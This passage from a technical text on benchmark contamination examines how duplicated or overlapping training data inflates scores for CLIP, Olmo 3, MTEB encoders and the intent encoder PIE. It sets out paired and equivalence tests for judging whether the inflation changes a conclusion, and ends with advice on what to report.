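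Adding support images doesn't always reduce this advantage. Ferragu and colleagues used CLIP to classify images by comparing them with the class names, with the average embedding of the support images, or with both. A captioned copy of a test image in the pre-training data helps the comparison with names most directly, because CLIP learned to match that image to its caption. One of their combined methods averages the probabilities from the two comparisons, so the names have the same weight with five support images per class as with one.

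### CLIP's search for duplicate images

In 2021 CLIP's developers checked whether the 400 million captioned pictures in its training data included images from 35 test datasets. They could have deleted the duplicates before training, but they would have had to know every future test in advance or retrain CLIP for each new one. They chose to measure the effect afterwards, in four steps:

1. Run a duplicate detector on each test dataset, inspect the closest matches by eye and set a similarity threshold for that dataset.
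2. Put the test images above the threshold in a set called Overlap and the others in a set called Clean. The full dataset is All.
3. Measure CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on each set and subtract the accuracy on Clean from the accuracy on All.
4. Test whether accuracy on Overlap is higher than chance variation would explain.

Step 3 gives the direct inflation, as in the decomposition for overlapping classes, but for single images. Step 4 uses a binomial test. If CLIP gets $x$ of the $n$ images in Overlap right, and its accuracy on Clean is $q$, the probability of doing at least that well without any advantage is

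$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

For example, suppose that accuracy is 60% on Clean and 70% on Overlap. If Overlap has 100 images, the p-value is about 0.025. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but above the limit of about 0.0014 that applies after correcting for tests on 35 datasets. If Overlap had 400 images, the same ten-point gap would be significant even after the correction.

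The detector found no duplicates in nine of the 35 datasets. Most of these contain synthetic or specialised images, and some contain only images made after CLIP's developers collected their data, so the detector seems to produce few false positives. The median overlap was 2.2% of a dataset's images and the average was 3.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and two of those shifts were significant after the correction.

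The largest shift was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images had duplicates. Dividing the shift by that share gives a gap of about 5 points between Overlap and Clean. So CLIP did noticeably better on the duplicated images, but there were too few of them to change overall accuracy much.

Country211, a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap at 21.5%. Its images come from a public photo collection that also supplied part of CLIP's training data. Accuracy still shifted by only 0.2 points, which implies a gap of about 0.9 points between the duplicates and the other images. CLIP's developers read the duplicates' captions and found that they often didn't mention the location, so the training data often didn't pair these images with the correct label.

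Comparing accuracy on the Overlap and Clean sets can be misleading when the detector flags false duplicates. On Kinetics-700, CLIP scored about 20 points lower on Overlap than on Clean because many of the "duplicates" were black frames from transitions between scenes. The detector matched them to black images in the training data, and no model can identify an action from a black frame. On CIFAR-100, the detector matched different pictures of small birds and planes because the images were low resolution.

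The binomial test cannot correct for such differences, because it assumes that images in Overlap are as hard as those in Clean. A useful control would run another model, trained without the duplicated images, on the same two sets. If that model also scored 20 points lower on the Kinetics-700 Overlap set, differences in image difficulty would explain the gap. The control is just as useful when the gap is near zero, since harder images in Overlap could hide a real gain from duplication.

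The detector can also miss duplicates. CLIP's developers found that it had good recall among the nearest matches, but they could not check all 400 million images. Any missed duplicates would be in Clean, where they would raise the model's accuracy and make the measured inflation too small.

### Duplicates with different wording

Text filters usually look for shared strings of characters or words, so they miss rewritten test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such items. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers rewritten versions of the same problem and more general problems with the same solution.

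They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. For each test item, they took close matches by cosine similarity and asked a language model whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model then checked the matches the first had accepted.

They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the harder programming problems in CodeForces. They then ran published filtering methods on the confirmed duplicates:

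| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, so the percentages describe only duplicates that the earlier filtering missed. The filters would probably remove a larger share from raw data. Even so, a developer's statement that training data passed a standard filter is weak evidence that it contains no paraphrases of the test.

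Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the language model missed some real duplicates. But the model also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as non-duplicates. At that rate, nearly every problem with 100 candidate matches would have at least one false match. The second check should remove many of these, but if the error rate were still 1%, 63% of such problems would have a false match. The CodeForces figure could therefore be too high. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates.

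### Gains on items without duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how duplicates affect scores. They randomly split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote worked solutions for the training items. As a control, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to check whether it had improved at that kind of problem in general.

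The benchmarks were MBPP, MuSR (multistep reasoning about a story) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). None is a classification benchmark with named classes. The table shows accuracy and includes one version of the semantic duplicates for MuSR and two for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark and training | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
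| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased, reordered and with new details | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
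| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, although only one half had duplicates in the training data. The control's accuracy barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, which is improvement on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

A control experiment tested whether similar text alone would have the same effect by training the model on the items in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to MuSR. None of these items were duplicates, and accuracy on MuSR stayed between 65.3% and 68.6%. But the closest items had a similarity of only about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show how training on closely similar puzzles would affect accuracy.

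The pattern was different on ZebraLogic, where exact duplicates helped both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changes made the training puzzles and their solutions too different from the test puzzles. Training on similar non-duplicates lowered accuracy further, to 22.9%. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, so many items in the "other" half were not new to the model. Its developers have since fixed this error.

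The controls are weak as well. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective. Olmo 3 scores 28.3% on it, and random guessing would score about 24%. A model that can hardly do a test may show no gain on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The control for MBPP is a better match because HumanEval is also a set of programming problems. After training on semantic duplicates, the model's HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than its score on either half of MBPP, so it seems to have learned something about programming in general.

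The worked solutions may also explain part of the gains. Training on them could teach Olmo 3 how Claude approaches a certain type of problem, and better solutions led to larger gains on MuSR. Comparing these results with those from training on equally good solutions to different story puzzles would show how much of the gain depends on duplicates.

### Gains at a realistic rate

A model that trains almost entirely on duplicates may behave differently from one that meets a few among many other texts. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic rate from MBPP. About 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, and the matches came from the closest 0.1% of the training data, so the rate for each test item is

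$$0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$$

or 4 in 10,000 training examples. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each item in one half of MuSR, 500 in all. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 examples without duplicates.

After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates were 13.2 to 16.9 points ahead on the duplicated half. On the other half, Olmo 3 was ahead by 11.4 points, Qwen3-8B by 9.9 and Qwen3.5-9B by 11.4. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because both versions of each model had the same amount of training.

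The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing of the three. After five passes, the versions trained with and without duplicates did equally well on the half without duplicates. Over the next five passes, the accuracy of the version trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on that half. That drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. Both Qwen models, by contrast, already showed a clear gain after five passes.

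The duplication rate used in the experiment may be too high for many benchmarks, because MBPP contains simple exercises that programmers often write about. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as widely copied as MBPP.

### What a clean subset misses

The sizes of these gains don't carry over to intent classification, because in these experiments a language model writes out a solution to a problem, whereas an intent classifier picks a label for a short request. But the results show a general weakness in comparing All with Clean. If training on duplicates also improves accuracy on the other items, the comparison understates the inflation.

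Let $A_0$ be the accuracy the model would have had without the duplicates, and $p$ the share of test items that have duplicates. Training on the duplicates raises accuracy by $g_{\text{dup}}$ on those items and by $g_{\text{clean}}$ on the rest. If both groups are equally hard, the comparison with the clean subset gives

$$A - A_{\text{clean}} = p\,(g_{\text{dup}} - g_{\text{clean}})$$

while the total inflation is

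$$A - A_0 = g_{\text{clean}} + p\,(g_{\text{dup}} - g_{\text{clean}})$$

The comparison misses $g_{\text{clean}}$ entirely. The next table applies both formulas to the results above, with $p = 0.5$ and gains in percentage points.

| Experiment | Gain on duplicated half | Gain on other half | Inflation by clean subset | Total inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 19.8 | 20.2 | −0.2 | 20.0 |
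| MuSR, realistic rate (Qwen3-8B) | 13.2 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 16.6 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

On MuSR, the score was 20 points too high, but testing on a clean subset would have shown no inflation even if a researcher had known exactly which items had duplicates. This test works much better for exact duplicates of MBPP, where most of the gain was on the copied items.

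Some of the gain on the other half may reflect learning that a researcher would want to count. The rise on HumanEval suggests that this is the case for MBPP's semantic duplicates. "Total inflation" in the table is the full effect of adding the duplicates, so it may include some of this learning.

CLIP's small shifts in accuracy need the same caution. They limit how much CLIP could have gained on the duplicated pictures themselves, but don't measure how much training on duplicated birds improved its accuracy on other birds of the same species. Earlier image research by Kolesnikov and colleagues (2019), which the CLIP paper cites, found little difference between removing duplicates before training and measuring their effect afterwards. This offers some reassurance, because removing them before training would also remove any gain on other images.

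In intent classification, a training copy of a test query almost certainly gives the model some advantage on other queries of the same class. A copied request for music, for example, strengthens the link between "play music" and similar requests, so the remaining "play music" queries are not a clean comparison. Mueller and colleagues compared LSAP's training utterances with the test utterances and found few close matches, which is evidence against copying but not against gains from a shared class. A researcher can reduce the problem by moving every query of an affected class out of the clean subset. Gains that spread to neighbouring intents would remain, and detecting them requires a model trained without the duplicates.

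That experiment would take little effort with PIE. One could find the training utterances closest to the test queries, read them to confirm the matches, and retrain PIE without the confirmed matches. For the control, one could instead remove the same number of other utterances with the same intent names, so that both versions still learn every label. Comparing the two versions on the duplicated queries, other queries from the same intents, and queries from the remaining intents would show how far the gains from duplicates extend.

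### MTEB's records of training data

Researchers can search for duplicates only if they know what the model trained on. Public benchmarks for text encoders now ask developers to declare this, and the best-known example is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *MTEB* (2022) describes the first version, which has 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task, including classification.

Its classification tasks resemble few-shot tests with an off-the-shelf encoder. The encoder stays fixed, and *BidirLM* (2026) explains that the benchmark fits a lightweight classifier, such as logistic regression, to the encoder's embeddings. If the dataset was in the encoder's training data, the embeddings may separate the classes before the classifier sees any labelled examples.

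*BitNet Text Embeddings* (2026) is a recent case. It reports results on the second English version of MTEB, and its 2.1 million training examples include Banking77 and the intents of MTOP, another collection of voice-assistant requests. Aarab lists eight English classification tasks from that version of MTEB. Five of them, Banking77 and four datasets of reviews, tweets and online comments, are also in the training list. A sixth sorts MTOP requests by subject. The other two, both based on MASSIVE, have no obvious counterpart in the training list.

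*BitNet Text Embeddings* follows an existing training recipe and discloses its datasets. Because the encoder has already learned Banking77's 77 intents in training, a high score on that benchmark measures how well it handles new utterances from those intents. The score is not evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar banking intents, even if no test utterance has a near-duplicate in the training data.

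MTEB's zero-shot score is the share of a benchmark's datasets on which a model did not train. *BitNet Text Embeddings* trained on five of the eight classification datasets, so its score for those tasks would be $1 - 5/8 = 37.5\%$. Over the whole English benchmark of 41 tasks, the same five datasets would lower the score by only 12 points, so a model can have a high overall score despite heavy overlap in one kind of task. *Maintaining MTEB* reports that the highest-ranking models on the older English benchmark achieve their scores by training on its tasks, and that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data.

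The project's software checks individual tasks more strictly. According to its documentation, MTEB's *Models*, the check combines the training datasets that the developer has declared, those declared for the base model if the developer adapted one, and any tasks that the project has marked as similar. A model counts as zero-shot only if none of these are among the chosen test tasks. If the developer has declared nothing, the result is "None" instead of yes or no, and a search for zero-shot models excludes that model. This corrects the leaderboard's early filter, which kept models with unknown training data.

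If a developer declares the data for the final training stage but the base model's data are unknown, the software still skips the base model and checks only the declared datasets. An encoder could therefore count as zero-shot on Banking77 even though nobody has disclosed whether its base model trained on that dataset. The records are also less detailed than in 2025, when they could specify which part of a dataset a model had trained on, such as the test split. The current format has only the dataset's name, so ordinary use of the training split looks the same as direct training on test items.

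Benchmark designers can change the benchmark instead of marking the models. For the second English version, *MMTEB* left out datasets that developers often use for training, including the search datasets MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Three small English models then did worse relative to the older version, probably because they had trained on those two datasets. Other tasks also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much this training had inflated their scores. The new version kept Banking77, and *BitNet Text Embeddings* shows how quickly developers can add a remaining test dataset to their training data.

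Rewording the test items tests more directly for an advantage from near-copies. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, used a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in MTEB datasets at test time. Across 11 encoders and 19 English datasets, scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 without the translations. People rated the paraphrases 4.07 out of 5 for quality, so most kept their meaning. But rewording can make a text harder even for an encoder that has seen no near-copies.

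The relevant comparison is therefore between encoders that trained on a dataset and encoders that did not. If rewording the dataset lowered the first group's performance no more than the second's, that would be some evidence that the first group had not simply memorised sentences. It would be little evidence about the effect of shared classes, because an encoder that has learned what "transfer money" means will also recognise a reworded request.

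## Deciding whether the effect changes a conclusion

An inflated score can still support a correct conclusion. One point of inflation matters little if one encoder beats another by seven points, but it can reverse a half-point lead. Researchers therefore have to state the claim before working out how much inflation would overturn it.

### How much inflation a claim can absorb

Suppose a bank wants an encoder that classifies at least 70% of requests correctly without examples. PIE's absolute score on Banking77 was 71.4%, so it meets this requirement unless the score was inflated by more than 1.4 points. The three shared intent names could have directly added at most 1.2 points, which leaves at least 70.2%. If the bank required 71%, the overlap could change the conclusion.

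PIE also scored 2.5 points higher than the paraphrase encoder it started from, which scored 68.9%. Overlap could explain this whole lead only if it raised PIE's score by at least 2.5 points more than it raised the starting encoder's.

A ranking of many methods changes when one method's extra inflation exceeds its lead over the next. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested how often this happens by comparing 47 public language models on four benchmarks, using each question's original wording and a paraphrase. A model that had memorised a question should do better on the original. The rankings from the two wordings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation that gave half of the models an advantage on half of the questions, the correlation fell below 0.97 only when the advantage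 reached about 16 points.

This result is less reassuring for few-shot classification. A correlation across 47 models can stay close to 1 even if the top two swap places. Paraphrasing also leaves any advantage from shared classes in place. Most importantly, exposure is unequal by design when one encoder has trained on labelled intents and the other has not. Some few-shot rankings have changed, with differences of less than a point on TruZe and several points after Kravets and colleagues unlearned classes from CLIP.

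A decision can proceed in four steps:

1. State the claim and the amount of inflation that would overturn it.
2. Compute the largest possible direct inflation from the overlap counts and the published scores.
3. Run a matched control if that limit is too large, or if concept overlap or gains on other classes could matter.
4. Compare the whole confidence interval for the inflation, not just the estimate, with the amount from step 1.

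### Noise from tasks, classes and seeds

Few-shot scores vary with the sampled tasks, the queries, the class split and the random seed used in training. The "±" after a score may describe any of these. *Effectiveness of Pre-training for Few-shot Intent Classification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports 82.4 ± 8.3% for its encoder on Banking77, averaged over 500 tasks. The 8.3 appears to be the standard deviation between tasks, so the standard error of the average is $8.3/\sqrt{500} = 0.4$ points. PIE's 71.4 ± 4.6% on the same dataset has a smaller deviation but comes from five class splits, so its standard error is larger, at $4.6/\sqrt{5} = 2.1$ points.

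Sampling more tasks from the same images doesn't remove the uncertainty due to which images are in the dataset. In few-shot image classification, researchers usually draw hundreds of tasks from one dataset and reuse the same images many times. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, call the resulting confidence interval "closed" because it covers only the variation from drawing new tasks from the same images. An "open" interval also covers the variation from drawing a new set of images, and they estimated it by using each image only once. With CLIP on 840 pictures of textures, the closed interval was ±0.56 points and the open one was ±5.60. On average, open intervals were about 3.8 times as wide as closed ones, although the paper's text accidentally swaps the two terms.

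PIE's evaluation reuses utterances in the same way. Banking77 has 13,083 utterances, or about 170 per intent, so a test split of 27 intents contains roughly 4,600. The public script makes 81,000 predictions per split, so it classifies each utterance about 18 times. At K = 0, with all 27 intents as candidates, PIE gives the same answer for an utterance every time, so extra episodes add no information. *FLEX* (2021), a few-shot language benchmark, instead used a sample-size calculation to choose its number of episodes, 90 per configuration.

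The choice of class split adds more variation because some sets of intents are harder than others. *The Devil is in the Details* (Mesgar, Tran and colleagues, 2023) kept all the intents from each HWU64 domain, such as music or calendars, in the same part of each split. Sung and colleagues list nearly the same class counts for HWU64, so their splits probably follow this rule too. Moving whole domains together could help explain why PIE's deviation is largest on this dataset.

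Across five splits, PIE's scores have standard deviations of 4.6 points on Banking77, 6.1 on HWU64 and 2.4 on Clinc150, which gives 95% intervals of about ±5.7, ±7.6 and ±3.0 points for the average scores. Removing the overlapping intents changed the averages by only +0.6, +0.9 and −0.3 points. These changes could still be real, because a hard split lowers the score both before and after the removal. Testing them requires knowing how much the change varies from split to split, which Sung and colleagues don't report. The published deviations therefore can't show whether the removal had an effect of less than one point.

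Training seeds matter when researchers retrain a model without the overlapping classes, because two encoders trained on identical data can still differ by chance. PIE's deviations across class splits don't measure this variation between training runs. Removing the overlapping classes from the test set leaves the model unchanged, so that comparison doesn't need a new seed.

### Comparing the same splits and queries

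In this invented example, researchers train one encoder with the overlapping classes and a matched control without them. They test both on the same queries in the same five splits.

| Split | With overlap | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4% | 64.7% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 68.9% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 70.7% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 0.7 |
| Average | 71.4% | 70.8% | 0.6 |
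| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.24 |

If the two columns came from unrelated splits, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points and the 95% interval would be −6.1 to 7.3. The paired differences give a standard error of $0.24/\sqrt{5} = 0.11$ points and a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.9.

Pairing works because the variance of a difference falls as the two scores become more correlated:

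$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Pairing usually helps less than in this example. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on the same tasks. At that correlation, pairing would reduce the standard error of the difference by about 43% if both methods' accuracies had equal variance. Across 135 comparisons of image methods, 57 were conclusive without pairing and 94 with it.

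In one case, the usual test put one method significantly ahead, but the paired test on tasks without reused images put the other ahead. Pairing alone cannot reverse an average difference, but the two tests also sampled tasks differently. The two procedures gave clearly different average accuracies on that dataset, probably because they weighted its unequal classes differently.

Even a paired test needs many queries to detect a small effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time. If $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single query and $n$ is the number of queries,

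$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{v/n}$$

Suppose removing the overlap changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of queries, so $v$ is about 0.1. The smallest detectable difference is then 1.3 points with the 4,600 queries in one Banking77 split, and 0.8 points with all 13,083 utterances.

These figures are optimistic because queries from one intent share a label and tend to become right or wrong together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. An overlap test should cluster by intent because overlap affects whole classes.

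Large language models that generate their answers add another source of noise because they may answer the same query differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming problems, where a difference typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, or 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well as pairing lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang warns that rerunning the same questions measures only the variation in a model's answers, not how the result would change with other questions.

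### A lead as a difference of differences

Let $A^0$ be the accuracy a method would have had without overlap, and $I$ its inflation. PIE's lead over its starting encoder is then

$$L = \underbrace{(A^0_{\text{PIE}} - A^0_{\text{start}})}_{\text{lead without overlap}} + \underbrace{(I_{\text{PIE}} - I_{\text{start}})}_{\text{extra inflation}}$$

Researchers can estimate the extra inflation by comparing how much each encoder's accuracy changes when they remove the overlap. Looking at one model alone can be badly misleading. On one of Xiao and Cheng's benchmarks, models that had not trained on the test still scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrased ones, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Subtracting this gap from a suspect model's gap avoids mistaking the added difficulty for inflation.

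The subtraction assumes that a harder or easier test changes both scores by the same number of points. *ConStat* (2024), which tests for contamination by comparing a model with reference models on two versions of a benchmark, warns that the relationship between scores on the two versions can be non-linear. The assumption is safer for PIE and its starting encoder, whose scores are fairly close, than for a strong method and a weak one.

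The worst case for PIE's lead over the starting encoder is that PIE classified every query from the overlapping intents correctly, while the starting encoder did no better on those queries than on the rest. In that case, subtracting PIE's largest direct inflation from its lead gives the smallest possible lead on the non-overlapping intents, with all labels still as candidates.

| Dataset | Starting encoder | PIE | Lead | Largest direct inflation | Smallest lead on other intents |
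|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 68.9% | 71.4% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HWU64 | 61.4% | 68.7% | 7.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Clinc150 | 76.3% | 83.1% | 6.8 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Liu54 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Shared names cannot explain the leads on HWU64 and Clinc150, and Liu54 has no shared names. The Banking77 lead is less secure. If the starting encoder's accuracy on the three overlapping intents was unusually low, at only 50%, PIE's lead on the other intents could be as small as 0.6 points.

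Noise also affects Banking77 most. The 95% interval for the lead there excludes zero only if the two encoders' scores correlate above 0.90 across the five splits. The threshold is 0.73 on Liu54 and 0.37 on HWU64, while on Clinc150 the interval excludes zero whatever the correlation. A high correlation is plausible, since Sung and colleagues made only one pass over the training data with a very low learning rate, but they don't report the scores for each split.

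The limits in the table do not account for concept overlap or for any gains that spread from overlapping intents to other intents. Subtracting those gains from the lead makes sense only if the claim excludes transfer between related classes.

Sung and colleagues' comparison of training datasets gives some evidence on both effects. After training on TOP and TOPv2 alone, PIE's average lead across the four test datasets was 4.8 points. Adding DSTC11-T2 brought in six of the eleven shared names but raised the average by only 0.2 points. If overlap had large effects, directly or through other classes, we would expect a bigger rise, unless the new data also did some harm. But the average could have risen by 0.2 points because of a 0.8-point rise on Banking77 alone, which is about a third of PIE's lead on that dataset.

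Researchers can also train every model on the task before comparing the two methods, so that both have the same exposure. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes this approach, called "train-before-test", and notes that results on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the training data chosen.

PIE's published results include a comparison of this kind. Sung and colleagues used ProtAugment to train PIE and its starting encoder on each dataset's training classes, then tested both on the test classes at K = 0. PIE's lead fell from 2.5 to 0.2 points on Banking77, from 7.3 to 3.1 on HWU64, from 4.7 to 2.5 on Liu54 and from 6.8 to 2.0 on Clinc150. This added training did not include the test classes, so much of PIE's original lead probably came from general practice at matching requests to intents.

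The claim that pseudo intents help needs a different baseline, a version of PIE trained without them. PIE beat that version by 1.8 points on HWU64 and 1.7 on Clinc150. Both versions trained on the same overlapping gold intents, so exposure to those labels alone doesn't explain the difference. Both leads also exceed the largest direct inflation, which was 1.0 points on HWU64 and 0.7 on Clinc150.

### How much overlap would erase a lead

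Suppose two methods are equally accurate on the clean classes, and the whole lead comes from the overlapping ones. If the better method is $g$ points more accurate on those classes, which make up a share $p$ of the test, the lead is $L = pg$. The share that would erase the lead is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{L}{g}$$

If the baseline does equally well on both groups of classes, $g$ is largest when the better method makes no errors on the overlapping ones. It then equals the baseline's error rate, so

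$$p^*_{\min} = \frac{L}{1-A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

For PIE, this is its lead divided by the starting encoder's error rate. The last column of the table assumes a smaller advantage, 10 points, on the overlapping intents.

| Dataset | Overlap found by name | Needed if PIE makes no errors on overlapping intents | Needed if PIE is 10 points better on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 3 of 77 (4%) | 7 intents (8%) | 20 intents (25%) |
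| HWU64 | 2 of 64 (3%) | 13 intents (19%) | 47 intents (73%) |
| Liu54 | 0 of 54 (0%) | 8 intents (14%) | 26 intents (47%) |
| Clinc150 | 6 of 150 (4%) | 44 intents (29%) | 102 intents (68%) |

On Banking77, the worst case would erase the lead if a search by meaning found just four more overlapping intents. Finding four more is plausible for a dataset devoted to banking, although perfect accuracy on all seven is unlikely. On Clinc150, the search would have to find 38 more.

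Overlap is a much greater threat in video classification. Gowda and colleagues found 69% overlap in UCF101, so a method that is only 2.9 points better on the overlapping classes can gain a two-point lead overall.

### Showing that the effect is negligible

A non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the test was too noisy to detect it. In the invented example, the unpaired interval from −6.1 to 7.3 points includes zero, but it also includes an effect large enough to erase most of PIE's leads. The paired result is significant, yet an effect of 0.6 points may be too small to matter.

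An equivalence test asks directly whether the effect is small enough. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest effect they would treat as negligible. They then try to reject both the possibility that the true effect $\Delta$ is at least $\delta$ and the possibility that it is at most $-\delta$. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, explain that rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding the 90% confidence interval entirely inside the margin:

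$$-\delta < \hat\Delta - t\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Delta + t\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated effect, and $t$ is 2.13 for five paired splits. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter. It also stresses that researchers should declare the margin before running the experiment.

The claimed lead gives a natural scale for the margin. Half the lead is a reasonable choice if losing more than that would change how one describes the result. For the 2.5-point lead on Banking77, the margin would be 1.25 points. Applied to the invented data, it gives these results:

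- The paired 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8 points. It lies inside the margin, so the effect is negligible for this claim.
- The unpaired 90% interval runs from −4.8 to 6.0 points. It extends beyond the margin on both sides, so the result is undecided.
- For a lead of only 0.5 points, the margin would be 0.25. The whole paired interval lies above it, so the effect is too large to neglect.

A test against the lead assumes that the lead is known exactly. If it is uncertain, it is better to calculate the lead that remains in each split after removing the overlap. The claim holds if the confidence interval for this remaining lead is entirely above zero.

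Researchers can also avoid disputes over the margin by reporting the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the paired example, this is $0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83$ points, which readers can compare with any lead they care about.

Retraining experiments need more runs than researchers often make. Knopov and Shvai give an approximate formula for the number of runs per version that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero:

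$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs. If PIE varied by 1 point between seeds, a margin of 1.25 points would require 11 runs per version, or 12 after a correction for small samples. Halving the margin would require about four times as many. In their own case study, which had the same ratio of margin to deviation, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. They advise at least five runs even when the formula gives a smaller number.

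A small effect can be more convincing when it is measured on many tasks. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) tested whether training on the unlabelled test texts inflated few-shot scores. The average bias was under one point on each of 25 classification tasks, positive on 12 and negative on 13. This is good evidence against a consistent large bias from unlabelled texts. However, the paper didn't test training on the labels, and a bias just under one point could still overturn a half-point lead.

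### What to report

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) looked for overlap statistics in developers' papers, reports and websites by searching for words such as "contamination" and "overlap". Using these words in a paper makes the results easier to find. A few-shot paper should report:

- **Overlap by class.** List each overlapping test class, the training label it matches and the number of training examples with that label. State the matching rule and how many overlapping classes each test split contains. If some data were left out to prevent overlap, say which. For example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues excluded the "Banking" and "Credit Cards" domains from their encoder's training data because they were close to the test data.
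- **Accuracy on overlapping and clean classes.** Give both figures for the new method and its baseline, with all labels as candidates and the number of queries in each group.
- **The control.** Explain what the control removed or replaced, how closely it matched the overlapping classes and how many times the researchers repeated it.
- **The interval.** Give the paired difference, its confidence interval and the margin. State whether the interval covers variation in tasks, queries, classes or seeds. Publishing the prediction for each query lets others pair the results with a new method.
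- **Any change of order.** Show the ranking with and without the overlap, with an interval for the difference between any two methods that swap places.
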